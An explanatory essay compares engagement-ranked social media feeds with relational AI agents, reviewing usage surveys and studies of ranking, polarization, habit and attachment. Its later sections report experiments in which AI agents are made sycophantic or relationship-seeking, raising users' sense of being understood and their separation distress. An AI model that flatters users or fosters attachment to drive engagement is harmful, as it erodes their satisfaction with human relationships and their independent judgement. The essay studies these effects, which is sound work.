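# Why Engagement-Optimized Feeds and Relational AI Agents Produce Different Kinds of Harm

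## What are engagement-optimized feeds and relational AI agents?

An engagement-optimized feed is a stream of posts that software ranks for each user, mainly by predicting which posts will hold that user's attention. TikTok, Instagram and YouTube all run such feeds. Engagement means use that a company can observe, such as clicks, replies, viewing time and return visits, and companies treat it as a signal of what people want. A feed is one kind of recommender system, which is software that selects and orders existing items. Shops also use recommender systems for products, and streaming services use them for films.

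A relational AI agent is an AI system that sustains what a user experiences as a continuing relationship. It writes its own replies, usually keeps the same name and manner, and may bring up things the user told it days earlier. Some of these agents are companion chatbots, which companies design and market as friends, partners or confidants. The Star's *Three-quarters of US teens use AI companions despite risks* (2025) gives Character.AI, Replika and Nomi as examples. Others are general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which companies offer for tasks such as searching, writing and coding, but which some people also use for company.

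Regulators increasingly treat the two products together. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a single law, proposed by the European Commission in September 2026, that covers both social media and video-sharing services and AI chatbots and companions, with different obligations for each. Whether it makes sense to regulate them together depends partly on how the products work.

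### One session on each system

When someone opens a short-video app, it has far more posts available than its most sophisticated models could assess in the moment, so a faster first step selects hundreds or thousands of candidates. These include posts from accounts the user follows, posts similar to ones they have watched, and posts watched by people with similar histories. Another model then estimates how likely the user is to react to each candidate in various ways, such as watching to the end, liking, commenting or swiping away. The software combines these estimates into one score using a weighted formula, sorts the candidates and shows the top of the list. Other rules usually remove forbidden material, spread out near-duplicates and insert advertisements along the way. The software logs how the user responds, including swipes and pauses of a few seconds, and uses this data to help choose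 later batches, sometimes within the same session.

When the same person opens a companion app and types that they have had a bad day, the reply comes from a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. The model generally carries nothing over from one message to the next, so the software around it assembles a new input each time. This input contains the developer's persona instructions (a name, a character, a way of talking), any stored notes about the user that look relevant, the conversation so far and the new message. The model writes a reply that continues from this input. Afterwards the software may save a new note, for example that the user has quarrelled with a sister, and that note can go back into the input a week later. In most products, then, the app seems to remember the user because the software gives earlier text back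 to the model, which itself stays the same.

A feed shows people posts that others made, and it may show the same video to a million viewers. A relational agent writes each reply for one person. A feed mostly infers what someone cares about from their behavior, while an agent often has the person's own account of things like a quarrel, a sister or a bad day.

Engineers train a feed's models on logged behaviour. A model estimates how likely a user is to finish a video, for example, and training adjusts it to bring later estimates closer to what users do. An agent's language model first learns language and facts from a very large body of text. Developers then adjust it towards preferred replies, a stage called post-training, often by asking people to pick the better of two answers. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson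 and colleagues (2025) point out that these ratings typically come from single interactions, while people use the models over long periods. A rater who enjoys one warm reply cannot report how the two-hundredth will feel. Kirk and colleagues see a parallel with social media recommendation systems, which also select for what appeals in the moment.

A company may later use product metrics to shape an agent. It can test two versions on its users and keep the one they return to more often, or use their thumbs-up ratings as training data. The more a company does this, the more the agent's training resembles a feed's. Outsiders can seldom tell how much these metrics influence a given product, so it would be wrong to assume either that every companion chatbot is built to maximize time spent or that none is.

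### Why people respond socially to machines

In 1956 Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described para-social interaction, the sense that radio and television audiences had of knowing a performer who did not know them. A host could create something like intimacy by chatting to the camera. Researchers now apply the term to AI, and Kirk and colleagues write of parasocial relationships with AI models. The term fits AI agents only partly, because they answer the user, which a television host could not do. Feed users form parasocial bonds too, but mostly with the people in the videos and much less with the software that ranks the videos.

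A second line of work, by Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves in the 1990s, is called "computers as social actors". They claimed that people automatically apply social rules to machines without believing that the machines are people. In one of the group's experiments, users evaluated a computer more kindly when that computer asked the questions than when they answered on a different machine. They were being polite to it, though few would have said, if asked, that a computer has feelings to hurt. The finding matters for agents because reminding users that "this is a machine" corrects a belief they may never have held.

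Social penetration theory, which Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out in 1973, describes how two people grow close by moving gradually from safe topics to private ones. Each disclosure invites another in return, and closeness grows with the breadth and depth of what they have told each other. An AI agent can prompt a user to disclose at any hour, but anything it discloses in return is generated text about a life nobody lived. Kirk and colleagues drew on this theory, and on the work of Nass and Reeves, to define relationship-seeking behaviour in AI as behaviour that invites a bond, such as claimed feelings and self-disclosure.

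Language seems to be a particularly strong trigger for anthropomorphism. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s chatbot ELIZA worked largely by turning users' statements back into questions, yet some users credited it with understanding, a response now called the ELIZA effect. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) propose the term "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds, for a broader version of this effect. Coherent, responsive or emotional wording gives the impression of a mind, even to someone who knows it came from a program. They also discuss an argument by the philosophers Cappelen and Dever that this impression fades quickly with ELIZA but persists with today's language models. Freire and colleagues reply that more consistent conversation would not show that the impression is correct, and might only strengthen the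 ELIZA effect.

### Companionship by design and companionship by use

These mechanisms don't depend on what a company calls its product. Many people treat a homework assistant as a confidant. Kirk and colleagues surveyed a census-matched sample of 2,028 UK adults before a month-long trial. In the previous year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, 8% weekly and 4% daily. Only 5% used AI designed for companionship, while 68% used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT. Younger people and heavy AI users were the most likely to seek such conversations.

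Surveys suggest that young people also use general-purpose AI tools for personal matters. When The Jed Foundation, a US suicide-prevention charity, and Surgo Health surveyed more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24, 12% had used generative AI for their mental health, and 69% of those had used tools not designed for that purpose. In Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a US survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 conducted in March 2026, ChatGPT was by far the most used tool. Among children who had used any AI, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it and 40% had practised conversations or social skills. "Relational" therefore has to describe a way of using a system as well as a type of product. A definition that covered only apps sold as companions would miss most relational use, a problem lawmakers have also faced.

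A notable share of children do use dedicated companions, though. Galissaire reports on a June 2026 survey of 970 French 11- to 17-year-olds that asked separately about general-purpose chatbots, AI companions, AI inside social media (such as My AI on Snapchat) and voice assistants. Among the 11- and 12-year-olds, 16% regularly used AI companions and 23% AI inside social media, despite minimum ages of 13 on most of these services. My AI is hard to classify as either a feed or a relational agent, because it puts a conversational agent inside a platform that already profits from repeated use.

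The most recent figures for teenagers and young adults come from a Gallup survey of roughly 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of those surveyed, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026). In a separate Jed Foundation survey of about 5,500 US students aged 9 to 17, nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and either as companions or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed (OPB, *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, 2026). These students attended 21 schools and districts enrolled with The Jed Foundation, so the sample is not nationally representative.

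Other surveys give much lower numbers. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson et al., 2026), a survey of 1,458 US teenagers in autumn 2025, found that 64% used chatbots, but only 16% had ever used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. *What Kids and Families Think About AI Across the EU* (Common Sense Media, 2026) found that 5% of teenagers in the European Union used AI for companionship and 18% for personal advice, while their parents guessed 20% and 33%. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) found that 4% of US adults used it for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice.

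Differences in age, country and date explain some of this spread, but wording probably explains a good deal more. Someone who talks through a bad day with ChatGPT may not consider it "companionship", while "when stressed" covers a wide range of uses. A 15-year-old in Texas told the reporter of the OPB story that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK because he was afraid of failing a chemistry test. Seeking reassurance this way belongs in the count, but it is very different from a romance with a Replika character. The much-quoted 72% of US teenagers who had tried an AI companion, from Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, includes anyone who had done so even once. A cautious reading is that personal use of AI is common among young people, but only a minority would call it companionship.

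Most young users don't seem enthusiastic about AI chatbots. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, October 2026) reported that 77% of US teenagers had used them in their free time and 47% did so at least weekly, but only 11% of teenage users enjoyed it "a lot". When asked which one platform they could not live without, 4% of the young people surveyed picked ChatGPT, while 32% of teenagers and 66% of 9- to 12-year-olds picked YouTube. Feeds remain a larger part of young people's lives, and they sometimes serve the same need. In the Gallup survey, 72% spent time online scrolling short-form content, and six in ten often or always scrolled when they felt lonely.

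### What counts as harm

A product harms someone when it leaves their health, relationships, judgement or other interests worse off than they would have been without it or with a safer version. Heavy use is not harm by itself. Neither is attachment, an emotional bond in which a person seeks contact, feels understood and is sad at separation, since people form harmless attachments to many things. Dependence is more worrying because the person continues to rely on the product when it no longer brings a matching benefit, or when that reliance crowds out other valuable parts of life.

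The most obvious harms are to the user, such as lost sleep, worsening mood, bad advice in a crisis or an unwanted habit. People around the user can also be harmed. A feed may spread a humiliating video of a classmate who has never opened the app, and an agent may agree with a user that an old friend was in the wrong, so that the friend loses the friendship without a chance to respond. Harm to society is harder to see in any single case because it consists of shifts across many people, for example in which kinds of political post get written or what a generation expects from a friend. Freire and colleagues sort the risks of treating AI as human-like by what is at stake rather than by who is harmed. They list twenty-one concerns under five headings: epistemic (what people know and believe), affective, human agency, normative, and societal and institutional.

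Displacement is the usual term for what a person loses by using a product instead of doing something else, such as sleeping, exercising or seeing friends. It can occur even if every minute with the product is pleasant. The size of the loss depends on what the product replaced. A teenager who spends an hour with a companion chatbot may lose nothing if they would otherwise have spent it scrolling, but may lose a good deal if they would have been at dinner with friends. A record of time spent in the app would be the same in both cases.

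## How do feeds that optimize engagement cause harm?

The score that decides a post's place in a feed is usually a weighted sum. The software multiplies the predicted probability of each reaction by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

Suppose a feed gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. Post A has a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45. Post B has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. The feed ranks post A above post B, although the user is twice as likely to like post B.

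The ranking depends on the weights. If likes and replies counted equally, B would rank higher, with a score of 0.11 to A's 0.09. A ranks higher only if a reply counts for more than about 1.7 likes. Companies can also give negative weights to signs of displeasure. If the user had a 0.3% chance of reporting post A, and a report had a weight of −100, A's score would drop to 0.15 and it would rank below B.

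Twitter (now X) published much of its ranking code in March 2023, so outsiders know roughly how it weighted different reactions. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, an independent analysis of the code, gives weights of 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the post's author then responds to. NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* puts the weight of a reply twice as high. On either figure, one reply counted for at least 27 likes. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* describes the code as a standard engagement-prediction algorithm like those most major platforms use, though Twitter held back the trained models and the data. X has since rebuilt the system around a newer kind of model, but xAI's *X algorithm*, the documentation for the 2026 version, still describes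 the final score as a weighted combination of predicted reactions. Mintlify lists blocks, mutes and reports among the reactions that count against a post.

A furious reply raises a post's engagement score as much as a delighted one. The order of posts matters too, because people mostly choose those near the top. Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's popular feed with the same posts in different positions. Moving a post from the top to somewhere between sixth and tenth place lowered the odds of someone choosing it by about 40%. Few participants thought position had influenced them, and position made no difference to how relevant, trustworthy or well made they found the posts.

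Researchers have described four main ways that ranking feeds by engagement can hurt people. Users may watch things they don't value, or develop habits they would rather not have. They may compare themselves unfavourably with others, on a platform they keep using only because everyone else does. Authors may learn to write whatever ranks well.

### Watching more than one would choose

A company that treats viewing time as a sign of what people want can misjudge them, even if its only aim is to make them happy. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a feed to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips, concludes that the guest loves chips, and refills the bowl. But the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. Kleinberg and colleagues assume a well-meaning company to show that the problem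 doesn't depend on greed.

In their model, each user has a reflective side and an impulsive side. The reflective side decides whether to open the app, and gets something out of each post until it has had enough. The impulsive side reacts faster. Whenever a post appeals to it, which happens with probability *p*, the user goes straight on to the next post without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. The expected length of a session and its expected value to the reflective side are then:

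posts viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Here *q* is the probability, after each post, that the user's reflective side still wants another, *v* is the average value of a post while that side still wants more, and *W* is the value of what the user would otherwise be doing. The first term in each line covers the posts the user wanted, and the second covers the posts they scrolled through after they stopped wanting more.

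In this example, *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9. The user wants ten posts on average and gains one unit from each. The table shows what happens when only the posts' moreishness increases.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Posts viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |

When *p* reaches about 0.91, the user views 20 posts and gains nothing overall. Beyond that point, the user's reflective side refuses to open the app, so use climbs steadily and then drops to zero, much as some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts. If the company had instead offered posts that held the user's considered interest for longer, raising *q* to 0.95 and leaving *p* at zero, the session would also last 20 posts, but its net value would be 20. A company that looked only at session length could not tell these two cases apart.

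Kleinberg and colleagues don't conclude that engaging content is bad, because moreish posts are often enjoyable too. When they are, use and value rise together up to a point. The model also doesn't show how much real scrolling belongs in the second term, which is an empirical question.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, looked for a gap between how people use Twitter and what they want to see there. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm had picked for each of 806 US users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about these tweets in shuffled order. Overall, they wanted to see tweets like the algorithm's picks very slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how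 widely answers spread around their average). For political tweets, they preferred the newest ones by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline, so there was a gap between use and preference, mostly for political tweets.

Users also rated the people who wrote the algorithm's picks as angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations for all tweets and 0.75 for political tweets. The picks expressed more hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies, and made readers feel worse about their opponents by 0.17 standard deviations. Users' choice of accounts can't explain these differences, because the picks were compared with tweets from accounts they had chosen to follow.

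Ranking tweets by what people say they want would not fix everything. When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets by users' stated preferences, anger and partisanship fell, but largely because users had rejected tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The audit also has limits. It captured a single moment, its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they had to consider every tweet instead of scrolling past the dull ones.

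### Habit and weak self-control

An hour of use today may also make an hour tomorrow more likely, an effect the potato-chip model leaves out because it treats each session as independent. The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested for this effect in *Digital Addiction* (2022), a randomized trial with about 2,000 US smartphone users. They paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their social media, video and web browsing over roughly three weeks. These participants used their phones less during that period and continued to use them less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is habit-forming.

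Other participants got a tool for setting daily limits on their future use and were not paid to use it. They cut their use by about 16%. Someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to want such a tool. Allcott and colleagues put these results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use.

That figure depends on the model's assumptions, and the trial covered whole apps, so it doesn't separate the effect of ranking from that of notifications, autoplay or messages from friends. It does give a rough estimate of how much people use these apps when they would rather not, which many people say they do. Even if the true figure is half as large, companies are counting as success a good deal of use that people would have preferred to avoid. Ranking plausibly contributes by choosing posts that the user finds hard to skip.

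### Comparison, and staying because others stay

A feed also gives people many others to compare themselves with. Some of the best evidence on this comes from before ranked feeds existed. Facebook opened to US colleges one after another from 2004, so Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (*Social Media and Mental Health*, 2022) could compare students at colleges with and without it. Its arrival worsened mental health by about a fifth as much as losing a job does. The pattern of results pointed to unfavourable comparison with other students as a likely reason, so such comparison evidently doesn't require an algorithm. A modern feed widens the comparison because it can show people the most striking bodies, holidays and bedrooms on the whole platform, as well as those of classmates.

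People who feel worse using a feed may stay because others are still on it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn et al., 2023) reports experiments with more than 1,000 US college students. On average, students would need $59 to deactivate TikTok for four weeks, or $47 to deactivate Instagram, while other students kept their accounts. When the deactivation would also cover the other students at their university, users would on average pay $28 for it to happen on TikTok and $10 on Instagram.

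The two answers are consistent. An account is worth having when everyone else has one, because the only person without one misses jokes, plans and news. This can be true even if most users would prefer that nobody had one. Continued use is therefore poor evidence of benefit, though for a different reason than the one Kleinberg and colleagues give, since these students may have perfect self-control and still be worse off. The trap also weakens the usual advice to log off, because anyone who does so alone misses out.

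### What authors learn to post

Ranking affects writers as well as readers. A writer who notices that angry posts reach more people has a reason to write more of them, and then even readers with chronological feeds will see more anger. William Brady and colleagues found signs of this effect on writers in *How Social Learning Amplifies Moral Outrage Expression in Online Social Networks* (2021), which analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. People whose outraged tweets had received more likes and shares expressed more outrage later.

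Professional authors can respond to a feed's ranking formula more deliberately. In 2018 Facebook began giving more weight to comments and reshares, under the name "meaningful social interactions". According to internal documents that The Wall Street Journal published in 2021, one political party in Poland told the company that the change had led it to shift from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative ones. This was the party's own estimate, and politicians have other reasons to go negative, but it is a fairly direct account of an author adapting to the formula.

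The people whose reactions count most may also be unrepresentative. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a small news site where each participant's behaviour changed the list that later participants saw. A click added one point to an article's popularity. In one version, highlighting the article added a large bonus, and reactions counted mainly towards the lists of people with similar politics. Participants with more extreme views highlighted more, so the articles they preferred rose in the list and more moderate participants read them more often. The experiment used a fixed set of articles and measured what people read, not whether they changed their minds. But it suggests that authors who write for the ranking will often be writing for the most committed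 part of the audience.

The harm feeds cause by changing what authors write is the hardest to test, because an experimenter can alter the feeds of a few thousand readers, but authors will go on writing for everybody else. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) suggest that the effects on authors could be larger than the effects they measured on readers.

### What happens when researchers change the ranking

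During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta altered the Facebook and Instagram feeds of tens of thousands of consenting users. Some got chronological feeds for three months. Others saw fewer reshared posts, or fewer posts from sources that shared their politics. People with chronological feeds spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but their attitudes and polarization did not detectably change. The other two changes had no detectable effect on polarization either. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) later pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithm during the study to limit untrustworthy news, so the researchers had compared chronological feeds with a ranked feed that limited such news more than usual.

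A later experiment suggests another reason for these null results. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023. For people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. For people who had been using the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological one did not measurably change political attitudes.

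The explanation seems to be whom people followed. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did, and fewer than half as many by news organizations. People new to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists, and the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was then nine percentage points higher than for people who had never switched. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off, as the one at Meta did, could therefore miss an effect that happened years earlier.

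This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Only about a quarter of participants started on the chronological feed, and they had actively chosen it, so they may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The direction of the shift probably depends on the platform and its owner. A conservative shift is no more harmful in itself than a liberal one. The worry is that a company can shift people's opinions by selecting the posts they see in a way they cannot inspect, and that turning the selection off doesn't reverse the shift. Neither switch changed users' well-being or their affective polarization (hostility towards supporters of the opposing party).

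More targeted changes do seem to affect this hostility. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which a browser extension reordered people's X feeds as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four of them. The experiment ran in the summer of 2024, with three days of normal feeds followed by seven of altered ones, and 1,256 people completed it. The extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed in one arm and added more of them in the other.

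On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Stanford University (2025) equates a two-point change with about three years of change in the US population. The confidence intervals are wide, and the lower end of the interval for the 2.1-degree effect is only 0.15. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while they scrolled, by about four or five points out of 100, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey.

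Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than milder ones. A feed could therefore amplify hostility mainly by amplifying politics. Accounts differ on whether a calmer feed reduces use of the platform. The 2024 version of the study found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, but reports on the final version, which *Science* published in November 2025, describe a small drop. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, people with calmer feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes, but ScienceBlog reports that they reacted at slightly higher rates to the posts they saw.

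Stray and colleagues tested similar ideas on a larger scale in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. They randomly assigned 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit to normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings, from September 2024 to February 2025. Three of the five came from a competition among researchers. Some rankings moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning. Others added posts likely to interest both parties, posts that defied political stereotypes, or articles from reliable news outlets.

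Taken together, the five rankings lowered an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by 1.5 degrees. Part of that narrowing came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party. Only two rankings had a significant effect individually: one that added news, and one that moved constructive posts up and toxic posts down. Moving constructive posts up without demoting toxic ones had no clear effect, but the difference between those two versions was also too small to be sure of.

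With the altered feeds, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. So a platform's existing ranking does not always maximize the time people spend there. Users also reported slightly worse experiences, and their well-being, knowledge of the news and support for partisan violence did not change. These effects are small, though they could be underestimates because the extension worked only on desktop computers and most people use social media on their phones. Even so, they give little reason to expect a better algorithm to repair American politics.

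### When people leave altogether

Deactivation studies measure the effect of a whole platform, since they take away friends, groups and event invitations along with the ranking. Before the 2018 US midterm elections, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020) paid a random group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. These users gained about an hour a day, and spent some of it watching television and some with friends and family. They became slightly happier, by about 0.09 standard deviations. Their political views became less polarized, but they also knew less about the news. Many went on using Facebook less after the experiment, which fits the evidence on habit.

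Researchers repeated the exercise with more than 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users for about six weeks before the 2020 election. This time deactivation had little or no effect on polarization. Gauthier and colleagues note that it may have reduced support for Trump, though the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. A later analysis found that deactivating Facebook improved emotional well-being by 0.06 standard deviations and deactivating Instagram improved it by 0.04. The Instagram effect came mainly from women under 25.

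Deactivation studies find fairly consistently that most people who leave social media for a few weeks feel a little better, even though they would demand payment to give it up. But these people left while their friends stayed. If Bursztyn and colleagues are right that social media is a collective trap, a whole school or university that left together might gain more, but studies of individual deactivation can't measure that.

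### The dispute over adolescents

Deactivation studies mostly recruit adults, while public concern is mostly about teenagers. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in adolescent depression, anxiety and self-harm that began in several countries in the early 2010s. He relies partly on timing and partly on surveys in which the heaviest users, especially girls, report the worst mental health. The US Surgeon General's 2023 advisory cited a study in which adolescents who spent more than three hours a day on social media had about double the risk of depression and anxiety symptoms.

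Other psychologists think this case is much weaker than it looks. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the differences in their well-being. Even that small link may exist partly because unhappy teenagers turn to their phones. Recorded rates of depression also depend on how often doctors screen for it and how willing teenagers are to talk about it. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that existing research did not show that social media changes adolescent health at the population level.

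Haidt and his collaborator Jean Twenge replied that "digital technology" is too broad a category because it includes both Instagram and television, and that the association is clearly larger when only girls and social media are considered. They also argued that comparing heavy users with light users misses harms to a whole age group. If a school's social life moves online, a girl without an account is affected too.

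A small average effect can also hide large differences between people. Ine Beyens and colleagues (2020) questioned 63 Dutch adolescents six times a day for a week. After scrolling through social media, 46% tended to feel better, 44% felt no different and 10% felt worse. The study was very small, but if close to a tenth of teenagers were seriously harmed, that would be a great many children, with little change in the average effect.

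The evidence for small average effects seems strong enough to cast doubt on the claim that social media explains most of the rise in teenage depression, but it does much less to rule out serious harm to a minority. Hardly any of this research examines ranking; most of it measures time on social media, which includes messaging friends and watching videos about homework. Studies by Gauthier and colleagues and by Stray and colleagues changed the ranking itself and found no effect on well-being, but their participants were adults. It is still largely unknown whether a different ranking would make teenagers happier.

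### Existing posts, other people and an adjustable order

A feed ranks existing posts, which affects who sees a video or an insult, how soon and how often. Most of the harm also involves other people. Users compare themselves with classmates who look happier, find it hard to leave unless their friends all leave at once, and see posts that strangers' replies have pushed to the top. Habitual use depends least on other people, since a person can scroll compulsively through cooking videos without caring who made them.

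The order of posts in a feed can be changed without changing the posts themselves. Piccardi and colleagues did this without the company's help, which makes feeds convenient to study and gives lawmakers a distinct feature to regulate. However, a new ranking won't undo everything the old one did. The X users who had started following activists kept following them after the algorithm was turned off, and a student who dislikes TikTok still has to persuade other students to leave.

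## How do agents that simulate a relationship cause harm?

A relational agent could harm someone who talks to nobody else, whereas feeds do most of their harm through other people. Researchers usually explain this harm as a chain of small steps, most of which look harmless.

Suppose a man tells a companion app that he has quarrelled with his sister. The app replies warmly and mentions details he gave, so he feels understood and tells it more the next evening. After a few weeks he has become attached. He looks forward to the conversations, is sad when he misses one, and uses the app more. He may keep relying on it after it stops helping him, or spend evenings on it that he would otherwise have spent with friends. If the company changes or closes the app, he may grieve.

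The attachment in the middle of this chain could be good for the man. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute lists several markers of attachment, and one is drawing enough security from the bond to go out and cope independently. If the app gave him enough confidence to ring his sister, few people would object to his attachment to it.

The chain as a whole is still a hypothesis. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, map many such pathways from design to harm and describe most of them as speculative. Researchers have tested some links much better than others:

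| Link | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Personal conversations increase attachment | Randomized trials, with mixed results |
| Responsive replies make users feel understood | Randomized trials |
| Relationship-seeking replies increase attachment | A large randomized trial |
| Attachment leads to more use | Correlations, and a trial that measured intentions |
| More use leads to dependence | Correlations |
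| More use displaces time with people | A randomized trial of mostly practical use, and correlations |
| Losing the agent causes distress | Users' accounts and observational studies |

The experiments cluster near the top because researchers can easily change how an agent replies, while making people depend on an agent is much harder and sometimes unethical.

### Feeling understood

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, studied 1,364 people over three weeks. They asked participants to discuss personal matters every other day with an AI agent that affirmed their views, a neutral one, or a challenging one, while a control group used no AI. People felt more understood by the affirming agent from the beginning, and this feeling grew over the three weeks. It also grew with the neutral agent, but more slowly.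 Neither agent retained information between conversations, so the increase didn't depend on the agent's memory.

By the end, people with the affirming agent felt nearly as understood by it as by the people in their lives. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral agent, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They spent just as much time with others, though. This suggests a harm that a study of displacement would miss, in which someone sees the same friends as before but enjoys their company a little less. Three weeks is too short to tell whether such people eventually see their friends less.

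### How small additions build up

A toy model shows how attachment could accumulate from sessions that are individually trivial. Suppose that attachment keeps 90% of its level from one day to the next, and that each session adds 1:

attachment today = 0.9 × attachment yesterday + 1

With one session a day, attachment is 1 after the first session, 4.1 after five and 8.8 after twenty. It never passes 10, because at that level the daily loss equals the daily gain. If the user stops after twenty sessions, attachment is still 4.2 after a week without contact, higher than it was after five sessions. With only one session a week, attachment never rises above about 1.9.

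Suppose that harm starts at a level of 5. A daily user reaches that level at the seventh session, although that conversation may be no different from the first. A reviewer who checked every message for harmful content could approve them all and miss the problem, and so could the people who rate replies during post-training.

The numbers in this model are invented, and nobody has shown that attachment follows such a rule. Real sessions probably don't all add the same amount, since people get bored and a bad reply could reduce attachment. The model only shows that repeated sessions can be unsafe together even if each one is safe on its own. Testing whether attachment does build up over repeated use would require experiments that last longer than one conversation.

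### A month with a warmer or colder agent

Kirk and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment of this kind. They used a steering vector, an adjustable change to a model's internal activity, to control how much relationship-seeking behavior the open language model Llama-3.1-70B showed.

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers collected thousands of pairs of replies, one inviting a bond and the other avoiding it, and used them to train a new list of numbers. Adding this list to the model's own numbers at one stage of processing made inviting replies more likely, and subtracting it made avoiding replies more likely. By first multiplying the list by a number from −1 to +1, they could make the model anything from cold and formal to very warm.

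The researchers steered the model instead of instructing it to be friendly because users can talk a model out of its instructions. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. However, steering the model to be warmer also made it more sycophantic, so some of the effects of "relationship-seeking" in this trial may be effects of flattery.

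The 2,028 UK adults in the main trial talked to the agent for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five dial settings and to either emotional and personal topics or debates about UK policy. They also varied whether the agent had access to earlier conversations, but this mostly made little difference. About nine in ten of those who began the conversations stayed until the last day.

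In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging and the relationship-avoiding ones more engaging than they had at first. They did not find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful at any stage.

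Separation distress, by contrast, increased. Each Friday, participants rated how far they agreed that they were sad the week's conversations were over. Ratings averaged 6 points higher with relationship-seeking versions. They rose by about 2 points a week over the trial, and somewhat faster at warmer settings. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access, whereas attachment in the toy model grows fastest at the start. This suggests that people may not notice how attached they are until the end is near.

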